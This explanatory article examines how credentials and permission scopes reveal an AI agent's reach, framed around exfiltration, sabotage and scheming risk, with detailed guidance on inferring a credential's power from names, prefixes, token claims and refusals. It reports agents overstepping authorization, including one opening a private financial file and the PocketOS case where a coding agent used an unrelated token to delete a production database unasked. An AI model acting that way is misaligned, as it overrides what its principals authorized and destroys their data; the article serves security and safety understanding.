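# Credentials and permission scopes as information about what an AI agent can reach

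## What are credentials and permission scopes, and how do they come into an agent's view?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write and test software, query databases and operate cloud services, and most of this work requires credentials. A credential is a key, token, password or certificate that proves an identity to a computer system. It often comes with a scope, the stated set of actions and resources it covers. For example, a token may let its holder read a code repository but not change the code.

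Credentials give an agent information as well as the ability to act. An agent that finds a database password in a configuration file learns that the database exists and that it can probably log in. An agent's leverage is the set of consequential things it could do with the access it has or could obtain. Two uses of leverage, exfiltration and sabotage, are of particular concern in AI safety. Exfiltration is copying protected material out of the system that holds it. For a model's own weights, this means copying them to a place outside the developer's control. Sabotage is deliberately damaging work, data or systems against the wishes of those responsible for them. Either could be part of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.

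The question is what an agent can learn about its leverage from the credentials and permissions it sees, and how far it could rely on that knowledge. The answer determines whether such knowledge should raise the estimated chance that exfiltration or sabotage would succeed, and whether scheming requires that knowledge at all.

### A coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a test fails. The scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and files, first sends the model a block of text containing the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and the developer's request. The model outputs a request to open the test file, and the scaffold adds the file's contents to the text. The model then requests a test run, and the scaffold adds the output, which includes an error message about a failed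 database login. To check the login details, the model requests the project's configuration file. The scaffold adds that file too, so the text now contains the database address, user name and password, along with anything else in the file.

A model's context is all the text it can read during a run, as opposed to what training stored in its weights. The developer in this example wanted a working test and never thought about credentials, but after a few minutes of routine work the context contains at least one.

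Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, represents a tool-enabled agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T its set of tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the authority available to the agent. In this account, security risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and spreads through the use of T. The notation usefully separates the agent's authority from the model, but it has no term for how much information the model has about P, which can differ greatly between two agents with identical tuples.

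### Who is asking, and what they may do

Computer security distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which concerns what that party may do. For an agent, authorization means what the people in charge have allowed, which can be less than its credentials permit. In the coding task, the password authenticates the agent as the project's database user. If that user has the right to delete tables, the database will delete them when the agent asks, even though the developer only authorized the agent to fix a test. A commentary in SC Media makes the same distinction for agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent may already be logged in to the user's email and cloud accounts, so a successful login is little evidence that it should take a given action.

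The credentials and identities that an agent meets come in several forms:

- An API key is a string that a program sends with each request so that an online service can tell which customer is calling.
- An OAuth token comes from a procedure in which a user agrees that an application may act on the user's account within limits. Those limits are the token's scopes.
- A cloud role is a named bundle of permissions that a program or person can take on, usually through temporary credentials.
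- A service account is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person.
- An SSH key is a file that lets its holder log in to a remote machine without a password.
- An environment file, usually named .env, is a plain-text list of settings that a program loads when it starts. Developers often keep keys and passwords in it.

CNOE, an open-source project for building developer platforms, has a guide for connecting an agent to the code-hosting service GitLab. The developer creates an access token and chooses its scopes, which limit what the token is supposed to do. The options include full access, read-only access and permission to write to repositories, and the guide advises selecting only what the task needs. The developer then copies the token into an environment file. The token's scopes can differ from its effective permission, which is what it can actually do once every policy,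 condition and network limit applies.

### Routes into the context

A model can learn about its access without seeing any secret, most plainly from system prompts and tool descriptions. If a tool's description mentions deployment to a production server, the model can tell that it can reach production, even though the scaffold keeps the key and uses it on the model's behalf. Much of this tooling now relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. The scaffold reads an MCP configuration file that lists the services to connect. The file often contains the key too, because popular setup guides show developers how to write it there directly, as GitGuardian found in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). An agent with permission to read the folder can open the file like any other.

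Agents also commonly get credentials through environment variables, which are named values that an operating system passes to the programs it starts. These values often include keys. GitLab warns in *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* that its agents can access every environment variable in the shell session except three named tokens. If a developer loaded a cloud key earlier in the session for another purpose, the agent can therefore reach it until the session ends.

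Logs and error messages can expose credentials that were never in the agent's own environment. Software teams use automated pipelines to build, test and deploy their code, and these pipelines tend to run with wider permissions than the agent that starts them. Goel gives the example of a pipeline that fails and writes API keys into its error log. The agent reads the log to diagnose the failure, as its user wants, and the keys enter its context.

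Installed skills can also bring credentials into an agent's context. A skill is an add-on that combines written instructions for the model with scripts that carry them out. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent framework places the instructions in the context, runs the scripts, and adds whatever they print to the context too. Programmers routinely print values while debugging. A forgotten print line may do little harm in ordinary software, but in a skill it delivers the printed value to the model. One skill for Google's office software printed both the token that gives access to the user's account and the token that renews it.

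Agents also leave credentials behind for later sessions. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes how this happens with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews's *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found more secrets in chat transcripts, agent memory files and deployment notes. An agent that later works in the same folder can read all of these.

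### Access without a visible secret

Unlike the routes described so far, ambient authority doesn't require any text to reach the model. It is permission that a program has because of where it runs, without presenting a credential chosen for the action. Chen and colleagues apply the term to skills that run on the user's own computer, since an installed skill inherits all the privileges of the program that hosts it. A browser agent that works inside the user's open sessions has ambient authority in much the same way.

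An agent may be able to use credentials that don't appear in its context. The clearest example is in cloud computing, where an administrator can attach a role to a virtual machine. When a program on that machine calls one of the cloud provider's services, the provider's standard software obtains temporary credentials in the background. The request goes through without anyone typing a key or storing one in the project's files. An agent on the machine could read the company's storage this way if the role allows it.

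Whether an agent has access and whether it knows about that access are therefore separate questions, which together give four possible cases. "Knows" here means only that the information is in the context, or that the model can work it out, so its later outputs can depend on it.

| Does the agent have the access? | What does it know or believe? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | That it has access | It reads an environment file with a working token that can change the code repository |
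| Yes | Nothing about it | It edits documents on a virtual machine whose attached role can read company storage |
| No | That it has access, wrongly | It finds a key in an old log, unaware that the owner has cancelled the key |
| No | Nothing, and there is nothing to know | It works on a copy of the code in a sealed container with no network and no credentials |

An agent can move between these cases during a single run. If the agent on the virtual machine tries to open a storage folder for some innocent reason and succeeds, it has discovered the role. An agent that wrongly believes an old key still works will learn otherwise when its login is rejected, although the attempt may also alert the key's owner.

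An agent can cause an accident with access it does not know it has. Goel tested this on a small scale with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each of four scenarios ten times without defences. In the scenario on ambient authority, where the environment variables contained secrets, the agent behaved in a way that Goel classed as unsafe in all ten runs. In another, the agent used a general command shell in four of ten runs for a job that required only reading and writing files. Ten runs of a scenario built to expose a weakness cannot show how often such behaviour occurs in everyday work. They do illustrate that an agent can use authority it does not need without planning to, whereas it can deliberately plan to use only access it believes exists.

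### How common exposure is

The most detailed evidence on skills comes from Chen and colleagues, who took a snapshot of a public marketplace on February 12, 2026, and sampled 17,022 of its 170,226 skills. They searched the instructions and code for words and patterns associated with credentials, and found at least one in about half of the sample. Closer analysis of the text and code narrowed these to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code and mock credentials, both under normal conditions and with hostile instructions planted in the material that the skill processed. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

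The study confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 leaked credentials through negligence and 83 were malicious. The negligent skills had 1,371 separate issues, 73.5% of which exposed credentials through logs, debugging output and similar channels. Printed output was the most frequent channel overall, affecting 394 of the 520 skills. The study describes 89.6% of the affected skills as exploitable, meaning that they leaked credentials while running. The tests used mock credentials, so this figure shows that credentials can leak this way, but not what a real key in the same place would unlock.

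The 3.1% figure does not cover every skill that brings credentials within an agent's reach, because Chen and colleagues count a leak only if the exposure was both undeclared and unnecessary for the skill's function. They classed another 907 skills as benign because they transmitted credentials openly and for a stated purpose. Those skills still connect the agent to accounts, so they also count in an estimate of its leverage.

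Figures for software in general come mostly from GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets and so has a commercial interest in the size of the problem. It scans public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets (credentials written directly into files), 34% more than in 2024. More than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when it tested them again in January 2026.

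Public code is only part of what agents read, and probably the smaller part for an agent working inside a company. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. In late 2025, malicious software called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and collected secrets from the computers that installed it. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 of these machines and identified 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which were still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. According to GitGuardian's summary page, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets. The text of the full report puts this share at about 30%, but the published counts per machine support the higher number. Infected machines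 are not a random sample of all computers, but they are the kinds of machine coding agents work on, namely developers' workstations and, in 59% of cases, servers that build and test code automatically.

Two further counts cover files that exist because of AI tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub during 2025 and verified that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. The rest are unverified, and some may still work. PostgreSQL database logins were the second most common type among the working secrets. The other count covers the file where Claude Code saves permissions. Apiiro, also a vendor, examined 104,185 public copies of this file in early November 2026 and found real secrets in 1,122 of them, about 1%, as iTnews reported in *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. The secrets included 379 database passwords and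 23 keys for Amazon's cloud, but Apiiro did not test whether they worked. GitGuardian studied the same file over a longer period, starting in January 2025, and included uploads that developers later removed. It found 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343 worked when detected, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). The two companies' totals differ by a factor of more than twenty, mainly because they measured different things.

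Anthropic disputes part of the explanation. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, argued that the program excludes the file from uploads when creating it, so people must have made the exposed copies by hand. GitGuardian replied that in the roughly 3,000 instances it reviewed, every secret was in an entry with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. The dispute hardly matters for what an agent can see, because the next session can open the file even if it never leaves the developer's laptop.

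These numbers measure where credentials are, not how often agents read them. Direct observations of agents reading credentials are much rarer, and the best documented one also comes from a vendor, the network security company NordLayer, whose monitoring product recorded it. TechRadar described the case in *'I leaked secrets'* in November 2026. A quality assurance engineer had asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an environment file for a single GitLab access token. The same file contained production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to the outside company that ran the model.

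Later, in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which brought more passwords and keys into its context. NordLayer's account contains no sign of scheming. The engineer's project had pointed the assistant to the file, and the assistant was looking for a token it had instructions to use. After the second exposure, it told the engineer that it had leaked secrets into the session and recommended replacing them.

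## What can an agent infer from a credential?

Without trying any passwords, an agent that reads an environment file like the one in NordLayer's case learns which systems the company runs and that someone expected this computer to connect to them.

An agent can infer what a credential gives access to from the labels around it, the form of the string, any readable contents, the issuing service's answers, and failed requests. The first three are already in the agent's context, so interpreting them sends nothing to the service, although the developer's record of the run normally shows which files the agent opened. The service's owner can log any questions the agent sends and any attempts to use the credential.

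### Names and locations

Programs look up settings by name, and developers usually choose descriptive names, so a variable called `PROD_DB_PASSWORD` most likely holds the password of a production database, the one behind the company's live product. An agent can often learn more from a database login, because a connection string contains the type of database, the user name, the server's address and the database's name.

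Chen and colleagues relied on these regularities when they searched agent skills for credentials. Their dictionary contained common words in variable names (such as SECRET and TOKEN), the openings of MongoDB and PostgreSQL connection strings, and the header line of a private key. It produced many false alarms. A skill's instructions may mention an API key only to tell the user to get one, so the researchers kept a match in the instructions only if the nearby text met another condition, such as containing a verb like "send" or "store". In code, they skipped comments and placeholders such as "your-api-key-here".

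A file's location is evidence of whether a credential in it is real and still works. Values in a folder of test data are often dummies. Even a real credential in public code may no longer work, since GitHub automatically revokes its personal access tokens when someone pushes them to a public repository. The same token in a private file on a laptop could still work, though GitHub also revokes tokens that nobody has used for a year. These rules cover only GitHub's own tokens. GitGuardian found that most secrets from 2022 still worked in 2026, which suggests that other issuers often leave leaked credentials active.

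A variable's name is only moderately reliable evidence of what the credential stored in it gives access to, because the computer never checks that the two match. A program works just as well with a production password stored under `TEST_DB_PASSWORD`.

### The form of the string

Many issuers start their credentials with a fixed prefix. GitHub gave each of its token types one in 2021, partly so that its secret-scanning software could detect them, according to its *Authentication token format updates are generally available*. A token that begins with `github_pat_` belongs to a user account and lasts for up to a year, or indefinitely if its creator chose that. A `ghu_` token lets an app act for a user and expires after eight hours by default. A `ghs_` token belongs to an app's installation and expires after one hour. An agent that knows these prefixes can therefore infer a token's issuer, kind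 of owner and rough lifespan. Because the issuer documents the prefixes, these inferences are close to certain for a genuine token.

A credential's prefix gives almost no information about its permissions. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, starts temporary access keys with `ASIA` and long-term keys with `AKIA`. A long-term key can belong to an ordinary user or to the account's owner, called the root user, whose credentials AWS describes as allowing full access to everything in the account. An `AKIA` key may therefore allow anything from reading one storage folder to controlling the whole account. The permissions of GitHub's `ghs_` tokens also vary. Some of these tokens are issued to automated workflows, and GitHub limits those to the repository that contains the workflow.

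Some identifiers contain information beyond their prefix. An AWS key has a public part, the key ID, and a secret part. Adobe's *Uncovering the hidden identities within AWS access keys* describes a tool that recovers the account number from the ID alone, even after the key has expired, and identifies what the key belongs to, such as a user or a role. WithSecure's *A bitwise analysis of AWS access key identifiers* reports that newer IDs contain the account number but an older generation does not. An identifier can be informative even if an agent can't log in with it. The training organisation SANS lists `AROA` as the prefix for a role, so an agent that sees an identifier with that prefix in a log can tell that the account has a role.

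A string can look like a credential without being one. GitHub's 2021 token format partly solves this problem. The last six characters are a checksum, so software can tell a real token from a chance lookalike without contacting GitHub (Willison, 2021), but it can't tell from the checksum whether the token still works. Most strings that resemble keys can't be tested this way. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched conversations between programmers and language models for anything that resembled an API key. The first pass picked out 1,380 conversations, many of which contained placeholders such as "insert_your_key". The researchers inspected 209 conversations by hand and confirmed actual API secrets in 111.

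### A token read claim by claim

Some tokens have readable contents. A widely used format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines it as a compact representation of claims, each of which is a name paired with a value. The issuer normally signs the claims so that a recipient can detect any change, but anyone who holds a signed JWT can still decode it into plain text. The standard also allows an encrypted form, which only the holder of the right key can read.

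Suppose an agent finds a token in a log and decodes it. The token and the names in it are invented:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "report-service",
  "aud": "billing-api",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "iat": 1793610000,
  "exp": 1793610900
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the server that created the token, apparently the company's login server. The subject, `sub`, is the identity the token represents. This identity looks like a program, so the token probably does not let its holder act as a particular employee.

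The audience claim, `aud`, limits where the token works. Under the standard, a recipient must reject the token if this claim does not name that recipient. The holder can therefore expect the billing service to consider the token and any other service that follows the standard to refuse it.

The `scope` claim takes more guesswork. It is not one of the seven claims that Jones and colleagues define, so its meaning depends on the billing service. By convention, "invoices:read" would let its holder read invoices but not create, change or pay them. The scope does not show whether the invoices belong to one customer or to all of them.

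The last two claims are times, in seconds since the start of 1970. The issuer created the token at 09:00 UTC on November 2, 2026, and it expires at 09:15. Recipients must refuse it from then on, although the standard allows some leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, for clocks that disagree. An agent that reads the log at noon can be almost certain that the token is useless. It still learns that the company has a billing service, that a program called report-service could read invoices from it, and that this program probably has a way to get new tokens, because a 15-minute token would not be much use otherwise. An agent could infer less from a token with no expiry time, because all seven standard claims are optional and a missing `exp` does not prove that the token lasts forever.

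These conclusions assume that the token is genuine. Without the issuer's verification key, the agent cannot check the signature, so it cannot rule out that a developer wrote the token by hand as test data. The text also does not show whether the issuer has revoked the token. Even when a token is genuine and current, its issuer may tell developers not to rely on its contents. In April 2026, for example, GitHub (2026) announced that its installation tokens would contain a JWT with details of the app and the installation, but told developers that their programs could not validate the JWT, which GitHub signs internally, and should not depend on it.

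### What the service answers

An issuer usually knows more about a token than the token's text contains. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way for programs that receive tokens to query the issuer when deciding whether to honour them. For example, a billing service that receives a token can send it to the authorization server that issued it. The server must report whether the token is active, and may also list its scopes, the person who approved it, the application that requested it, its audience and its expiry time.

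A reply about a token from the system that decides whether it is valid is far better evidence than the token's name or prefix. The reply can still go out of date. A service may store it for a while to save time, and if someone revokes the token in the meantime, the stored reply is wrong.

An agent that has only found a token usually cannot look it up through introspection. OAuth treats a token's contents as opaque to the application that uses it, and the introspection standard requires callers to prove that they are authorized. Otherwise an attacker could submit guesses until one was valid. An agent that works inside a company's own service may be able to make the query, because the standard lets software that both uses and receives tokens rely on the same credentials for both roles, unless the authorization server requires separate ones.

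The authorization server can shorten the list of scopes it gives to each service, even an authorised caller, to prevent the caller from "learning more about the larger network than is necessary for its operation", in Richer's words. The standard therefore treats a list of scopes as information about a network that its owner may want to withhold.

Many services also have a simpler function that returns the account a key belongs to. A successful response also shows that the key works, but often not what it permits. The holder has to use the key to make the request, so the service can log the request under that account.

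### What refusals show

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, distinguishes an agent's belief from its permission. Belief is the survey's term for the agent's representation of the outside world, and permission is what the surrounding system grants. A refusal can correct a mistaken belief about permission, but only for one action on one resource at one time.

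An agent can learn more from some refusals than from others. Web services conventionally return one error code when they do not accept the credential and another when they accept it but forbid the action. The agent can infer from the second code that its credential works but does not permit the request. Some services instead return "not found" for anything the caller is not allowed to see, so the agent cannot distinguish a forbidden repository from one that does not exist.

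When introspection reports that a token is inactive, the token may have expired or been revoked, the server may not recognise it, or the caller may not be allowed to check it. Richer recommends that the server give no reason, to avoid disclosing its internal state. On GitHub, a valid token can also fail because an organisation requires single sign-on (a central login for all its members) and the token's owner has not yet approved it for that organisation. An agent could easily mistake the missing approval for a missing permission.

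A successful request is stronger evidence, because it proves that the credential allowed that action. It doesn't prove that the credential allows others, so an agent that can read a file may not be able to change it. An agent usually cannot confirm that it could delete a database without deleting one, so its belief about its most destructive permissions often remains an inference. A service that logs requests will also have a record of every attempt, including failed ones.

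### Six entries in one configuration file

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug for an invented online shop and opens this environment file, in which square brackets replace the secret parts:

```
STAGING_DB_URL  = postgres://app:[...]@db.staging.example.com/shop
PROD_DB_URL     = postgres://reports:[...]@db.prod.example.com/shop
PAYMENTS_KEY    = sk_live_[...]
CODE_HOST_TOKEN = github_pat_[...]
DEPLOY_ROLE     = arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/shop-deploy
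MODEL_API_KEY   = sk-[...]
```

| Entry | What a reader could conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Staging database | The shop tests new software against a PostgreSQL database at this address, through an account called "app" | Whether the password works; whether the account can change data; whether the data are invented or copied from customers |
| Production database | The live database has the same name and probably a similar structure; an account called "reports" can log in, perhaps only to read | The account's actual rights; whether the server accepts connections from this computer |
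| Payment key | The form matches a secret key from the payment company Stripe for real, not test, transactions | Any limits on the key; how much money the account handles; whether large transfers need a person's approval |
| Code-hosting token | It is a GitHub token of the fine-grained type, which belongs to a user account | Which user; which repositories; whether it can change code; when it expires |
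| Cloud role | The shop has an AWS account with this number and a role that probably installs new versions of its software | Whether this agent may take on the role; what the role permits |
| Model-provider key | The shop's software probably sends requests to a language model | Which provider; the spending limit; which models it covers |

The cloud entry is the name of a role and contains no secret. To use the role, the agent would need an identity that the role's settings allow to use it. The agent might already have one through ambient authority, if it runs on a machine that the company uses for deployment, but it cannot tell from the file. The prefix of the model-provider key is weak evidence of which company issued it. Chen and colleagues list `sk` as a sign of an OpenAI key, but other providers' keys begin with the same letters, and the variable's name does not identify the company.

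Together, the entries support conclusions that no single entry does. The shop seems to keep its code on GitHub, run its software in Amazon's cloud and take payments through Stripe. The two database addresses differ in one word, so the staging database is probably a copy of the live one used for testing. If the company replaced every key in the file, an agent that had read the old version could no longer log in with it, but this outline of the business would still be correct.

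### What training supplies and what the context supplies

A language model interprets such a file using general facts stored in its weights about formats, services and the permissions that companies typically grant. It learned these facts from the large amount of documentation and code in its training data. The context supplies the particulars, which are the secret itself, the account and the names.

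Interpreting the `DEPLOY_ROLE` entry requires both the file and knowledge from training. From training alone, a model could know that AWS role names take this form, that the twelve digits are an account number and that a deployment role can usually change running software. It would not know that this shop exists or what its account number is. A reader with the file but without that training would see only letters and digits, including the words "role" and "deploy". Together, the file and the training support the conclusion that one role in account 123456789012 could probably change the shop's live software. Whether a model would need these details to scheme is a separate question.

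Besides credential formats, a model's general knowledge can include how often credentials grant more access than needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's finding that the identities it examined across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. A model that has learned this pattern has reason to expect that a credential permits more than the current task requires, but it cannot tell from the pattern what a particular credential permits.

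Knowledge in the weights also goes out of date. Before 2021, GitHub's tokens had no prefix and contained only digits and the letters a to f. The format changed again in 2026, when installation tokens grew from 40 characters to about 520. A model trained before that change might dismiss a valid new token as malformed because of its length. GitHub warned that ordinary software could make the same mistake. It later let developers request either format so that they could find programs with a fixed token length built in (GitHub, 2026). An agent with web access can correct outdated knowledge by reading the current documentation into its context, but no public documentation contains particulars such as the shop's account number or keys.

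### How well models make these inferences

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on whether models recognise credentials. The researchers used a public collection of 97,479 strings from 818 GitHub repositories, all of which resembled secrets. People had checked each string by hand and judged 15,084 to be real. The researchers gave two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a balanced sample of 3,000 strings, each with 200 characters of surrounding code, and asked whether each string was a secret.

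The answers were scored with F1, which combines the share of flagged strings that were real secrets with the share of real secrets that the model flagged. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored about 0.84 without examples. With several labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.94 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.88.

Identifying the type of secret was harder. Across eight categories, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.81, weighted by category size, and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.73. GPT-4o scored 0.96 on private keys, which often come with an unmistakable header line, but 0.71 on API keys and 0.62 on database and server addresses, though the whole collection has only 162 examples of those addresses.

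Much smaller models did better after Rahman and colleagues trained them on part of the collection. Mistral-7B, for example, identified the type correctly in 98% of cases. The training did not change the text the models read, so the 200 characters must have contained enough information in most cases, and GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to use it. Part of that knowledge may be trivial, such as how the collection's labels distinguish "generic secret" from "other". The results probably understate what agents can do in late 2026, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are old models and an agent can open the whole file, look at the code that uses the variable and consult documentation.

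Judging what a credential permits is a bigger task than recognising one, and there is little published evidence on how well agents do it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given agents a set of credentials, asked what each would let them do and compared the answers with the effective permissions, though one may exist. The closest studies observe what agents choose to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one in which agents could choose between tools with different levels of privilege. Over 544 scenarios, 6 of the 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. This result doesn't show whether the agents misjudged the tools' permissions or judged them correctly and ignored the difference.

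Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents stay within what the user asked for. They built 286 tasks from documented incidents and ran four models on them, with three scaffolds and two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs. They made technical permissions broad enough that an agent could always take the action the user had not authorised. Agents took that action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

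In one run, a user asked an agent built on Gemini 3.8 Flash to look in its workspace for a quarterly target. The agent searched the computer's environment variables and then folders outside the workspace, where it opened a private financial file. It learned what it could reach by exploring, but nothing in the environment variables or file system marked where its authorization ended.

Authorization depends on what people want, which an agent cannot infer from a credential but can ask about. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a simulated user who answered questions but did not volunteer the limits of the agents' authorization. Agents consulted this user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, scaffold, reasoning effort and type of task. However, the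 agents decided when to ask, so they may have asked in runs where they were already being more careful.

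## When does an agent's real reach differ from what the credential suggests?

The system that receives a request decides whether to carry it out, usually based on rules that the credential does not show. A credential can therefore permit less or more than its name, format and stated scope suggest.

A request generally succeeds only if the identity has a grant for it, the grant falls within the organisation's limits, the resource's rules allow it, and the request meets any conditions on time and network. An explicit denial in any of these rules overrides a grant.

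### How AWS evaluates a request

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, refuses requests from everyone but the account's root user unless a policy allows them (AWS, 2025). An administrator can grant access by attaching an identity policy to a user or role, or a resource policy to the resource itself, such as a storage bucket.

Other policies can cap what these grants allow, but they grant nothing themselves. A service control policy caps whole accounts within an organisation, while a permissions boundary caps a single user or role. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, even a user with the AdministratorAccess policy, which allows every action on every resource, can't use a permission that the organisation blocks. A service control policy also limits the root user of a member account, but it has no effect in the management account, from which the company runs the organisation.

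"Intersection" is slightly too simple, because grants can also add up. Within one account, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a grant in either the identity policy or the resource policy is normally enough. For a role, the calculation is approximately:

```
effective permission = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ O) − D
```

I is the set of actions the role's identity policies allow, and R is the set that resource policies allow the role. ∪ combines the two sets. B is the permissions boundary and O is the organisation's ceiling, and ∩ keeps only the actions that are in every set. D is the set of actions that any policy explicitly denies.

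What a credential allows can change from one request to the next, because a policy statement can include conditions. In AWS, these can depend on the time, the caller's network address and how long ago the caller passed a multi-factor login, among other things. A role that can read a bucket from the office at noon may be unable to read it from a hotel that evening. Limits outside the policies can also reduce an agent's reach. For example, a firewall may block the connection before AWS evaluates the request.

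### An administrator that can read one bucket

Suppose the invented online shop keeps old records in a separate AWS account with three buckets. An agent runs on a machine that can use a role named `Administrator`, and it reads in a setup file that this role has the AdministratorAccess policy. The table applies the rules one at a time.

| Rule | What it contains | What the role can still do |
|---|---|---|
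| Identity policy | Allows every action on every resource | Anything in the account |
| Organisation's ceiling | Allows only the storage service | Read, change or delete the contents of all three buckets |
| Permissions boundary | Allows only reading, and only from the office network | Read all three buckets from the office |
| Resource policies | Explicitly deny this role in two of the buckets | Read one bucket from the office |

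From the setup file alone, the agent would expect to control the whole account. It would also have trouble finding out why it was wrong, because checking whether an account belongs to an organisation requires a separate permission, which the ceiling in this example blocks. AWS advises people to ask their organisation's administrator whether a service control policy caused a refusal.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a similar case, in which a company appoints a junior administrator to create user accounts. One of his policies allows him to list the contents of a particular bucket, but he can't do so because his permissions boundary includes no storage actions.

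### How reach can exceed the visible permissions

A credential can also understate reach, as it does for the same junior administrator. He can't read any storage himself, but he can create a user who can, so AWS concludes that the company effectively trusts him with its storage. Even a complete list of the actions open to him would leave out the access he can set up by taking them.

The user he creates has a boundary that doesn't mention AWS's service for storing secrets, but the user can still retrieve a particular secret if the policy on that secret grants this user access. The formula above would exclude the secret because the formula describes a role. When a resource policy in the same account grants access directly to an individual user, the boundary doesn't limit that grant unless it explicitly denies the action. A reader who saw only the boundary would wrongly conclude that the secret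 was out of reach.

Reach can also depend on the route a request takes. AWS lets an administrator deny deletions made through AWS's MCP servers while still allowing the same role to delete things directly, so a refusal through a tool doesn't prove that the role lacks the permission. An administrator can also restrict a role to one geographical region, but the rule controls where requests go, not where their effects occur. For example, changing a bucket's replication settings in a permitted region can affect copies in other regions.

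### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later, before he knew whether the data still existed anywhere.

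According to Crane, the agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is separate from the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

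Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. He writes that Railway did not warn him that the token also worked for everything else in its API, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, and Crane says deleting it took nine seconds.

Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, so Crane restored his most recent other backup, which was three months old. Customers were arriving the next day, a Saturday, to collect cars they had reserved in the missing months. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

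Railway published its version a few days later. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token had account scope, Railway's widest, which covers everything in the account across all its workspaces.

The two accounts disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and says a project token can cover just one environment. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. His list includes no token for domains only, which supports Crane on that point. A token for the staging environment would have protected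 the production volume, but possibly not the volumes in staging.

Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. He says the loss was immediate because Railway's API, unlike its dashboard, did not hold deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

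Both sides agree on the deletion, and Railway could check the token's scope and the request in its own systems, but the staging task, the unrelated file and the token's original purpose come from Crane's account. He had a grievance against both vendors, but he had little reason to invent details that made him look careless about storing the token.

The agent's reason for acting is much less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. A model produces this kind of explanation afterward from the text in its context, so it may be a plausible reconstruction and not the actual cause. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent judged deletion a reasonable step, but this is probably not independent evidence, because a hosting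 provider can't see the reasoning behind a request.

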